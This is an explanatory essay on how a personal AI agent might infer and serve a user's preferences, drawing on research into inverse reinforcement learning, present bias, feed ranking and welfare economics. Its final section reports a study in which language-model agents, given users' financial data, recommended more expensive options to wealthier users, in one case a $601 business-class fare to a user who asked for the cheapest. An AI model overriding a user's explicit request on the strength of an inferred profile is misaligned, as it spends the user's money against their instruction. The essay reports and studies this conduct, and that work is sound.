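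A perfectly accurate model of Dana would only reproduce her behaviour, including the late takeaways. To do better for her than she does for herself, an agent also needs a model of her mistakes, to determine which parts of her behaviour to copy and which to change. Christiano writes, "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Developers usually improve a model by making it more accurate, but accuracy can't identify the right error model, because models that predict her behaviour equally well can differ on which choices were mistakes, as the rows of the table do.

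Imitation is often enough, as it was for the meeting lengths the Calendar Apprentice suggested. Christiano accepts that a simple model of human error can work in narrow domains where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company.

Personal agents already do more than imitate their users when they give advice. In OpenAI's sample conversation, ChatGPT treated some of the user's restaurant meals as mistakes when it proposed a cap on dining out.

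Christiano also thinks the question may have no clean answer. Evolution shaped human decisions, so a principled account of what the brain optimises might be "reproductive success", which people don't want an agent to pursue for them.

### How wrong can a behavioural model be?

Any behavioural model a developer chooses will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors a learner can tolerate with unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if the learner is still guaranteed to find a reward function equivalent to the true one. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires the two reward functions to agree on which ways of behaving are best, and the stricter requires them to rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

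A learner that assumes people behave optimally fails even the weaker standard if its model is at all wrong. It treats everything Dana does as the best possible choice given her values, so one careless evening can change what it infers about them.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann model infers what she values from how often she chooses each option. It meets the weaker standard as long as, in every situation, she chooses the best option more often than any other, whatever the reasons for her other choices. If cooking were best for her and she cooked on three nights out of five, the learner would correctly infer that cooking was best, whether distraction, forgetfulness or boredom led her to order food on the other two.

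However, Dana does not meet this condition if she has present bias, because she orders takeaway more often even though cooking is best for her. The Boltzmann model can therefore handle many kinds of occasional error, but not a bias strong enough to make the worse option her usual choice.

The Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard only if its sole error is the value of β. A wrong β mattered a lot when the agent had only four nights of data, but with unlimited data it only scales all the estimated rewards by the same factor. This assumes that one β applies to all her choices. If she chooses carefully on Sundays and carelessly late at night, a learner with a single β will misjudge how much dinner matters to her compared with other things.

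### Why small errors can have large effects

A slight error in an agent's model of a person can lead it to badly misjudge what the person values. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024 for the discount rate, the factor by which a person reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. In 2023, they had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct answer. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between unrelated reward functions.

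They explain the result with a three-state example, which also works for Dana's meals. Suppose she can shop and then cook, or do neither, which is worth 0. Once she has shopped, she always cooks. The agent considers two explanations:

| Explanation | Shopping | Cooking | Total with a discount rate of 0.9 | Total with a discount rate of 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana dislikes shopping and enjoys cooking | −4 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 |
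| Dana adores shopping and hates cooking | 896 | −990 | 5 | −4.9 |

A learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 can't tell these explanations apart, because both make shopping and cooking worth 5 in total. If the true rate is 0.91, the two explanations lead to opposite advice.

Of course, hardly anyone loves shopping or hates cooking that much, so a sensible prior would make the second explanation very unlikely. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is a worst case, and that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem. But then the developer has to be sure that the true reward function is among those that remain.

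Small errors in observing behaviour can also matter. If Dana orders takeaway on 50.1 per cent of nights, miscounting a few nights could reverse the preference the agent infers. This is harmless if she hardly cares what she eats, but Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even when every reward function must have a certain size. Large rewards can almost cancel out, as they do for the Dana who adores shopping, and so barely affect behaviour.

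Nobody is likely to know Dana's exact discount rate, since published estimates for people vary widely. Her rate may not even be constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites extensive research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant rate does. In this model, value falls steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that.

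### Putting the bias into the model

One reply is that developers can model the biases they know about. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Its algorithm infers what a person wants together with what they believe, how noisily they choose and whether they are biased towards the present, by comparing many possible combinations of these.

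The learner models a biased person as dividing the value of a benefit after a delay d by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the bias. With k at 1 and the delay in days, that person would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. On day 30, they would change their mind and take the $100. A "naive" person does not foresee this change, so if Dana were naive, Dana might buy vegetables on Sunday and let them rot. A "sophisticated" person foresees it and may try to prevent it, as Dana might by deleting the takeaway app.

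In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone chooses a doughnut shop on two trips out of three and a vegetarian café on the other. A model that leaves out time bias infers that the person prefers the doughnut shop. Their model, which includes this bias, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because temptation can explain the visits to the doughnut shop.

An agent can infer that someone prefers the option they choose less often. But the probability of 0.59 is not much better than even, and it depends on the researchers' prior assumptions. For instance, it rises if they assume that very noisy choices are less likely. They also chose which biases to include, while Armstrong and Mindermann refer to hundreds.

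Evans and colleagues compared the model's explanations with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people saw someone take an efficient route to the café on two earlier trips, then either stop for a doughnut or take a long way round. The participants gave their highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model's explanations of temptation are similar to people's. It can't show that the assumptions shared by the model and the judges are correct, because nobody had an independent record of what the person in the example wanted.

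### When a bias is informative

An agent that knows Dana's bias can sometimes learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. Suppose it knows that takeaway is worth 6 to her and that she halves later benefits, but doesn't know whether cooking is worth 10 or 20. A rational Dana would cook in either case, so her choice would not reveal which value is correct. A biased Dana orders takeaway if cooking is worth 10, because half of 10 is less than 6, but cooks if it is worth 20, because half of 20 is more than 6.

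In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people in small artificial environments and found that all but one of the biases they tried could let a learner infer a person's values more accurately than it could for a rational person, provided that it knew the bias. In a separate simulation of drivers merging into traffic, those who planned further ahead behaved in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. The most short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the learner gained 0.70 units.

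When the learner wrongly treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the results could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. It often did better when it knew the type of bias and was wrong only about the strength. Likewise, in the evening example, any weight on later benefits below about 0.83 leads to the correct conclusion that cooking is better for Dana.

These findings are more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem. The two are compatible because Chan and colleagues measured average results with a limited set of possible reward functions (64 in their first experiment), whereas Skalse and Abate asked what a learner could guarantee in the worst case.

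The difficulty is finding out which bias a real person has. Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because they could not check an inferred reward function against a real person's true one. Asking people what they wanted would have required assumptions about how biases affected their answers.

Some researchers try to learn the behavioural model from data instead. Chan and colleagues report that an earlier team saw very limited benefits from this, which the team attributed to the brittleness of its neural network. Better networks may overcome that problem, but an agent that uses the same choices to learn both how Dana chooses and what she wants still needs an assumption to separate the two.

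### Asking the user

Dana can also tell the agent that she wishes she cooked more. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that speech is also behaviour that the agent must interpret. An agent could treat anything a person says as an attempt to achieve some effect, much as voters may not take a dishonest politician literally.

In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases for the agent. These examples help it interpret psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about each other, and it learns to separate the three much as people do. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to be enough. Armstrong argues, for instance, that the bias in the social security experiment is formally very close to a matter of taste. Someone who pays more for chocolate after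 seeing a high number seems to be making a mistake, but someone who pays more for a gold wrapper may just like gold wrappers.

The optimistic scenario looks more plausible now than in 2020, because language models have learned from a great deal of such writing. But they also pick up normative assumptions in training that may not suit a particular user. For example, behaviour latticing identified a tension between one participant's research and his cooking, which he did not see as a problem.

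Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If biases affect the two differently, mismatches between them could help reveal those biases. This could work well for Dana, who may order takeaway but approve of cooking. The agent would still have to decide whether her behaviour or her approval was more biased, since she might approve of cooking only because it sounds more virtuous. The method would also miss any bias that affected both equally.

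Interpreting Dana's answer to even a simple question, such as which of two weeks she preferred, requires a model of how she compares them. She might add up the good moments in each week, or mostly remember how it ended. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of whether people can be influenced to express preferences in a way that more closely fits the model used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements. If this works, the learner's assumption becomes more accurate, but researchers still have to decide which model people should follow.

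### Looking inside the person

Sleep data can make exhaustion a more likely explanation for Dana's takeaway meals, but it can't show whether ordering takeaway when she is tired is a mistake or the better choice for her.

Even a complete view of a person's brain would still need interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls her opponent Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict the same action, although they assign her opposite rewards.

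If Alice were a computer program, a reader could look at the code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But the reader would have to know that a variable called "cards" really represents cards. Brain activity has no such labels, so researchers would have to work out what each pattern represents before they could infer Alice's aims from it.

Dana can supply some of the missing assumptions herself. If she tells the agent that takeaways after ten are usually a mistake, it can stop treating each late order as evidence that she prefers takeaways. She can also withdraw that statement later, which she couldn't do with an assumption hidden in the agent's code.

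Dana's judgement may not be stable, though. She might call the takeaway a mistake at breakfast and a well-earned treat at ten at night. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

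## Which preferences should the agent serve when they conflict?

Even if an agent knew everything about a user, those facts would not determine which of her preferences it should serve when they conflict. Suppose Dana orders takeaway on most working nights, says she wants to eat less of it, and would decide, after a weekend's thought, to cook twice a week. An agent that knew all this would still have to choose whether to offer her a takeaway menu at ten o'clock on a Tuesday night, because it would act differently depending on whether it followed her behaviour, her words or her considered view.

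Companies that rank posts and videos have faced this choice for years and have mostly followed behaviour. Much of the theory and evidence therefore comes from feeds, but the same conflict arises when an agent arranges someone's dinner.

### Two selves sharing one user

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform whose operators want to help its users but can see only how much people use it. The model leaves out advertising, so any harm in it comes from misreading users rather than exploiting them.

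The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Suppose Dana watches short videos while she waits for her takeaway. Four numbers describe her visit:

- v is the average value of a video to her reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
- W is what she gives up by watching one more video instead of doing something else.
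- q is the probability, after each video, that her reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a video hooks her impulsive self, so that she watches the next one without deciding to.

A user's reflective self can close the app only after a video that fails to hook her. It also decides whether to open the app, taking her impulsive self into account.

A visit has two phases. At first the videos are worth her time. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each one brings her v − W. Then she has had enough, but she carries on until a video fails to hook her. That adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W. So

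benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Raising p increases the number of videos and reduces the benefit. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8, the results are:

| Probability that a video hooks her (p) | Average videos watched | Benefit to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a visit would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. If a platform made its videos steadily more tempting, her use would nearly triple and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey" and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the platform's heaviest users.

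Now suppose the platform finds videos that hold her reflective self's interest for longer, with p at 0 and q at 0.9. She watches ten videos on average, as in the third row, but her benefit is 20 instead of 5. The platform can't use the length of her visits to tell these two cases apart.

Temptation isn't always bad for her, because more tempting videos may also be better. If v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, her benefit peaks at about 11.5, when p is about 0.55. Heavy use can also be a misleading sign of benefit when impulse isn't involved. For example, someone may sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody offered them a short one. A personal agent that counted conversations as a sign of success could make the same mistake.

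Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a few users how long they had wanted to stay. If Dana wanted to watch five videos and watched ten, the gap implies p is about 0.83. Her agent could likewise ask how many takeaways a month she would like and compare her answer with her bank record.

However, the model doesn't show that the reflective self is the real Dana. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they side with the reflective self, and they leave whatever the impulsive self enjoys out of the benefit. This is a normative assumption, and as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, no amount of behaviour can supply assumptions of this kind.

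### What it costs to steer an algorithm

A user who knows that a service misreads her can try to correct it by refusing what it offers. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worthwhile. In the model, her reflective self decides whether to accept a suggestion, and her impulsive self determines how long she spends on it. The algorithm maximises that time and learns about her from what she accepts.

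Suppose a food app shows Dana one suggestion each evening, either a takeaway menu or a quick recipe. Menus keep her in the app for longer, so the app favours them. A recipe is worth 10 to her and a menu 8. If she ignores tonight's menu, she loses 8. If the app responds by switching to recipes, she gains 2 on each later evening, so she needs four of them to recover her loss. In general, refusing pays only if she looks ahead over more than

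r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

suggestions, where r(a) is the value of the tempting suggestion and r(b) the value of the one she would rather have. Here the threshold is 5. If a menu were worth 9 to her, it would be 10. A tempting suggestion is therefore hardest to get rid of when it is nearly as good as what she wants. If she doesn't look that far ahead, her best strategy is to accept every menu, and the app will keep showing them.

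The threshold applies when enough of the app's other users want menus that the app can reasonably guess that someone it knows little about wants them too. If enough users want recipes instead, Dana gives up little or nothing by steering.

A button that takes a little effort to press can help, because people who like menus have no reason to press it. If Dana spends twice as long on a menu as on a recipe, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each suggestion is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves, so steering a real service is probably harder.

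Dana has an easier option with a personal agent, since she can tell it to stop suggesting takeaways. But this works only if the agent gives her request more weight than the takeaway she orders two nights later.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Twitter, now X, ranked posts by predicting user actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 people in the United States installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. People decide whom to follow, so this second set reflects a deliberate choice.

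Participants then saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about its tone and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
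| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to a plain list of recent ones, and for political tweets they preferred the list. The algorithm was therefore serving a preference that users revealed through their behaviour but did not fully endorse when asked.

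Milli and colleagues then built a third list for each person, from the ten tweets out of about twenty that the person had most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. With so few tweets to choose from, the list may have lacked civil posts from opponents that people would have welcomed. Even so, a stated preference can be unwise. Dana might tell her agent to hide every message about her spending and regret it by the end of the month.

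In a later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 Americans how much they cared about broader values such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, then measured how often posts expressed each one. People's stated values correlated moderately with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed (0.30 on average), but negatively with the values the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

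The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies partly explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to ones they objected to, and X's ranking gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The study didn't test this explanation directly, and its data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. A personal agent that counts messages as interest could make a similar mistake, suggesting more restaurants after Dana sends three messages complaining about a restaurant suggestion.

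### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that such systems predict what someone will do when they should be working out the mental state behind it. They call the second task an inversion problem because the system has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that nobody recorded. Similarly, a submarine's sonar can turn an echo's return time into a distance only by applying the physics of sound in water.

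Their main example is an invented "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and restocks it. The owner can't resist Doritos but doesn't want to eat too many, so they have always compromised by buying a few small bags. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones, then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to. Dana's agent could similarly learn to order a takeaway before she gets home.

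More data of the same kind would only improve the predictions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues recommend comparing behaviours that need different amounts of thought. On social media, clicking a link is nearly automatic, while reading an article to the end is more deliberate. When the two diverge, the system should be less confident about what the person wants. For Dana, reordering last night's meal with one tap is automatic, while planning a week's shopping is deliberate.

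Partial solutions can still help. Search engines improved when their designers corrected for people's habit of clicking on results near the top, even though the designers understood little else about what each searcher wanted. Similarly, the pantry could keep restocking vegetables as usual while treating it as uncertain whether the user wants the Doritos.

Tiredness shows how Dana's case differs from other inversion problems. Developers use radiologists' judgements to train software that reads X-rays, but radiologists' errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know of no such system that accounts for this fatigue. A developer could fix this by recording how long each radiologist had been working, and Dana's agent could use her calendar in a similar way. However, whether a patient has a fracture doesn't depend on what the radiologist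 concludes, and no similar independent fact establishes what Dana should have had for dinner.

Somebody therefore has to choose which mental state the system should infer, and not everyone would make the same choice. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues choose what people would pick if they decided more deliberately. They add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean".

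### Deferring to her choices

The simplest policy is for the agent to order the takeaway. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force them to do anything, and an agent that controls Dana's accounts has some power to force her. The economist Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have defended a related view, which defines a person's welfare directly by what they choose rather than by their well-being or any aims behind the choice.

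The best argument for this position is that Dana knows things about her life that her agent doesn't. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrate this with retirement savings. When employers enrol workers in a savings plan by default, savings rise. But the workers then have less to spend, and some may cut back on visits to ageing parents. Payment records don't show how much those visits matter to them. Likewise, Dana may use the hour she saves by not cooking to phone a friend.

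Ludwig and colleagues express the disagreement as an error term:

error = what the person chooses − what they would choose after careful thought

People who defer to a user's choices treat the error in those choices as zero, or as too small to justify interfering. Designers who change a default assume that most people err in the same direction. Typical recommender systems are built on the assumption that errors cancel out on average. All three assumptions could be wrong for Dana if she orders too many takeaways when she is tired and too few when she is saving money.

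Deferring to people's choices is a problem because those choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. Hausman (2025), in *Banishing the inner econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, gives two examples. People choose a cafeteria dish more readily when it is prominently displayed, and they value a coffee mug about twice as highly once somebody has given it to them. Dana's agent decides how to display her options, so if she tends to tap whatever is at the top of the screen, the choice it defers to is a result of its own layout.

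### Deferring to what she would endorse

Ludwig and colleagues want software to help people reach "reflective equilibrium", a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls. They mean the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. Such a choice may still turn out badly. Software can do some of the considering for the person.

Their model is a savings programme called Save More Tomorrow, in which workers could talk to a consultant and then commit part of their future pay rises to a pension. Of 315 employees, 286 wanted the advice. Those who met the consultant made different choices, which a single default would have missed: 28 per cent raised their savings at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase.

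Dana's agent could hold a similar conversation on a Sunday. It could show her what she spent on takeaways last month and which evenings look busy, and she might decide to cook on Tuesday and order in on Wednesday. The agent would then buy the ingredients for Tuesday. This would help her correct a mistake she thinks she is making, rather than one the agent has inferred.

Ludwig and colleagues suggest checking whether a decision is close to reflective equilibrium by presenting it to some users in other ways and seeing whether they change their minds. If Dana keeps to her plan whether the agent first mentions the cost or the washing-up, that is some evidence that she means it. They call the test imperfect, and a stubborn person would also pass it.

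This approach becomes riskier when the agent skips the conversation and guesses what Dana would conclude. Both of them can look up an order, but a judgement she has never made is only the agent's guess. An agent confident in its guess could justify cancelling almost anything she does. The conversation also carries a risk, because an agent that helps her reflect may change what she wants.

### Is there an inner preference to find?

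The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden raised a deeper objection in 2016. They argued that much of behavioural economics pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that causes errors. On this view, correcting the errors would reveal the person's true preferences. They found no psychological evidence that this inner agent exists.

Someone with perfect memory, attention and willpower could want either cake or fruit in a cafeteria. How the food is displayed could still affect their appetite, and that wouldn't necessarily be a mistake on their part.

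*Process rationality and human wellbeing* reports a related complaint by the economist Mario Rizzo. Behavioural economists rejected the idea that people are consistently rational, but many of them still held that people ought to be. It is not obvious why Dana's tastes at breakfast and at ten at night need to agree.

If the objection is right, it undermines both the appeal to reflection and the earlier calculation of Dana's present bias, which assumed that cooking and takeaway each had a fixed value to her. Without fixed values, there is nothing for the bias to distort, and the agent would be estimating a true preference that doesn't exist.

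The objection probably applies to some of Dana's preferences more than others. She may love choir whatever the time and however the question is framed, and an agent could reasonably treat that preference as stable. Her view of takeaway could depend on the time, her mood and the photograph on the menu. Ludwig and colleagues can also reply that a conversation may help Dana form a preference where she had none, but then the agent can no longer defend its advice by claiming to have found what she already wanted.

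### Discarding only mistaken choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose an approach to behavioural welfare economics that does not rely on an inner preference. Option x counts as better than option y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available. They call this an unambiguous choice and write it as xP\*y. The relation cannot be circular, so it never ranks cooking above takeaway, takeaway above toast and toast above cooking. They also prove that no other standard can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling what people choose.

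Suppose Dana picks cooking over takeaway when the agent asks at breakfast, and takeaway over cooking when it asks at ten. Neither is unambiguously better for her. But if she never chooses to skip dinner when either is available, both are better for her than going hungry. The agent has learned that it should make sure she eats, but not whether she should cook or order takeaway.

The agent can discard choices that rest on a demonstrable misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of an American visitor to London who looks left, sees an empty road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. The visitor misread the situation, so nobody should conclude that they wanted to be hit. Similarly, if Dana orders a curry because she has forgotten the soup in her fridge, or because the app hid the delivery charge, the agent can ignore that order as evidence of what she wants without judging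 her tastes.

This is the most cautious of the positions, and it keeps the agent from passing off its own opinions as corrections. But it often gives no answer. Each new setting in which Dana chooses differently removes another comparison, so the agent may draw fewer conclusions the longer it watches her. The rule also doesn't cover the hardest cases. When Dana is exhausted, she still knows exactly what she is ordering and what it costs. Calling that choice an error requires a further argument, which would probably rely on what she would prefer when rested.

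### Giving the agent a role instead

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from richer values, such as health, friendship or thrift, and a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. Some of these values may not be comparable on a single scale, and then no utility function represents them properly. The paper proposes that an AI system should follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects could agree on.

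A good human assistant can deal with Dana's dinner without a theory of her true self. They order the takeaway when she asks for it and don't lecture her. If she has asked to be reminded of her plan to cook, they remind her once. They don't accept a commission from the restaurant. A dietitian who knew the same facts about her would rightly behave differently, because she would have hired the dietitian for another purpose. What an agent should do likewise depends partly on what Dana took it on for, which helps to explain why complete knowledge of her would not be enough to decide it.

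Norms can also protect people other than the user. An agent that considered only Dana's preferences would have no reason to warn her choir that she was going to miss a concert, unless she wanted them to know.

But no established role fits a system that reads a person's bank account, inbox and pulse. Accountants, doctors and friends follow different norms, and Dana's agent does some of the work of all three. The company that sells the agent will write most of its norms, and that company has its own interests. Assigning the agent a role also doesn't settle which preferences it should serve, because a good assistant serves the client's wishes and has to know which of them count.

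When Dana asks for a takeaway at ten at night, the agent's role as an assistant mostly determines what it should do, because an assistant would order it. The role is less helpful at six, when she has asked for nothing and the agent must decide whether to mention the vegetables in her fridge.

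## When does an inferred profile override what the user asked for?

Dana asks her agent for the cheapest fare. The agent can see her bank balance. It could book the slow journey for 30, as she asked, or infer from her balance that she would rather pay 55 to arrive three hours sooner. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested 13 language models in a similar position. Most recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, and one did so by a wide margin even when the user had asked for the cheapest.

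### What Dana can pay and what she would pay

Dana's ability to pay is the money she has available. Her willingness to pay is the most she would give up for a particular thing. *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations*, a guide to health economics, treats that amount as a sign of the thing's value to her. Either amount can be larger, since a person on a tight budget may badly want something they can't afford, and Dana can afford many things she wouldn't buy.

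If Dana would pay 2 to save an hour, she would pay at most 6 extra for a journey three hours shorter, whether she has 1,000 or 100,000 in the bank. Her balance limits what she can spend, but it doesn't determine how much she values her time.

Wealth is also a poor guide to how people feel about spending. *Tightwads and Spendthrifts* (Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein, 2008) describes people who spend less than they would like because paying is painful, and others who spend more than they would like because paying bothers them little. The two groups have similar incomes. Dana could be in the first group or just saving up, and her balance would look the same either way.

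The balance is still weak evidence, and an agent could combine it with her request. Suppose that 70 per cent of people with her balance would prefer the faster journey. Of those people, 10 per cent would ask for "the cheapest fare", compared with 60 per cent of those who prefer the slower one. After her request, the probability that she prefers the faster journey is

0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28

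Even if an agent expects Dana to pay more, it should revise that expectation when she asks for the cheapest fare. Her request is evidence of what she wants, and it is also an instruction. Past choices sometimes predict what people want better than their instructions do, but Dana's bank balance doesn't show which trains she has chosen, and being able to afford a higher fare doesn't mean she has authorised the agent to buy one.

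### Identical requests from richer and poorer users

Priyanshu and colleagues ran about 325,000 trials with 32 invented users, all called Alex. The users differed in their finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each factor had two levels, such as a high net worth or living payday to payday, and the 32 users covered every combination. The 16 wealthy users therefore had the same mix of jobs, health, events and neighbourhoods as the 16 poorer ones.

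The agents had to recommend flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans in Colorado or PhD programmes in computer science. In the flight trials, the user asked for a flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight or a flight under $200. The user also gave a reason that revealed nothing about wealth, such as wanting to compare options.

The agent then searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. Prices were the same for every user, so the agent could affect the cost only by choosing different options. The researchers measured how much the average price of the recommended options differed between wealthy and poorer users. They repeated the trials with 14 levels of access to personal information, from none to a full profile or inbox.

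Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where their results were reliable. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall, with a gap of $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance when it could look up the whole profile. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122. The extra money bought wealthy users better cabins, more direct flights and insurance with lower deductibles, among other things.

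For flights and insurance, most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users rather than cheaper ones to poorer users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended flights that cost $85 more to wealthy users and $51 less to poorer ones. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less. This imbalance could arise partly because agents have little room to go lower, if they recommend fairly cheap options by default. For PhD programmes, the larger shift was the downward one for poorer users.

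More capable models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Two of the weakest had almost no gap for flights, but for different reasons. Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30 per cent of trials, while GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87 per cent but hardly used what it found.

### Working out wealth from emails

In some trials the agent had no profile and could only read the user's inbox. Each inbox held ten emails, two for each characteristic. Rich and poor users received emails with the same subject lines but different contents. Under "Your Annual Tax Filing", for example, a wealthy user's email mentioned capital gains of $847,000 and a poorer user's mentioned an income of $31,400. These emails had nothing to do with flights, but they made the user's wealth easy to infer.

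With subject lines alone, no model showed a significant gap. With the whole inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as with the profile. Some models had a much larger gap when they could open only two emails:

| Flight gap | Two emails | Whole inbox | Full profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $248 | $59 | $198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $175 | $91 | $177 |
| GPT-5.5 | $149 | $41 | $92 |
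| GPT-5 | $68 | $23 | $107 |

The agents chose which emails to open, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two, it chose the financial ones in 97 per cent of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that when the agent reads more emails, the others dilute the financial information. If so, Dana could make the problem worse by limiting how many messages her agent may read, unless she also decides which ones.

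### Good service or an override?

When a user asks only for "a flight", recommending different flights to rich and poor users may be good service. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthier people may prefer a better cabin and poorer people may want something they can afford. The study recorded what the agents recommended, but it couldn't measure whether anyone would have been happier with it. The invented users also had no past bookings, so the agents had little except their circumstances on which to base personalised advice. Dana's agent could see that she nearly always buys cheap tickets, which is better evidence of what she wants than her balance is.

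Recommending a more expensive flight based on a user's profile is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest one. In one trial, an agent without personal data was asked for the most affordable fare and recommended a $91 economy ticket. Given the same request, an agent that had read three emails about finance recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

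Not every model overrode the request by this much. Priyanshu and colleagues report results for three models when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. Because each figure averages five recommendations, a gap of $20 could mean that one of the five flights cost $100 more. That would still depart from the request, but a user who read the whole list would probably find the cheap flight on it.

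Opus 4.8 therefore had the largest average gap for flights but mostly followed requests for the cheapest flight. Its $198 average covers all four kinds of request, so most of the gap must have come from users who asked for comfort or mentioned no price. For those users, the gap might reflect good service.

Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may read "cheapest" relative to what it thinks the user can comfortably afford. An agent sometimes has good reason not to take the word literally. The fifteen-hour journey, for example, is a bad option for nearly everyone who could take a quicker one for a little more, so the agent would have the same reason to question a poorer user's request. The gap in the study isolates the part of the agent's behaviour that depends on the user's money.

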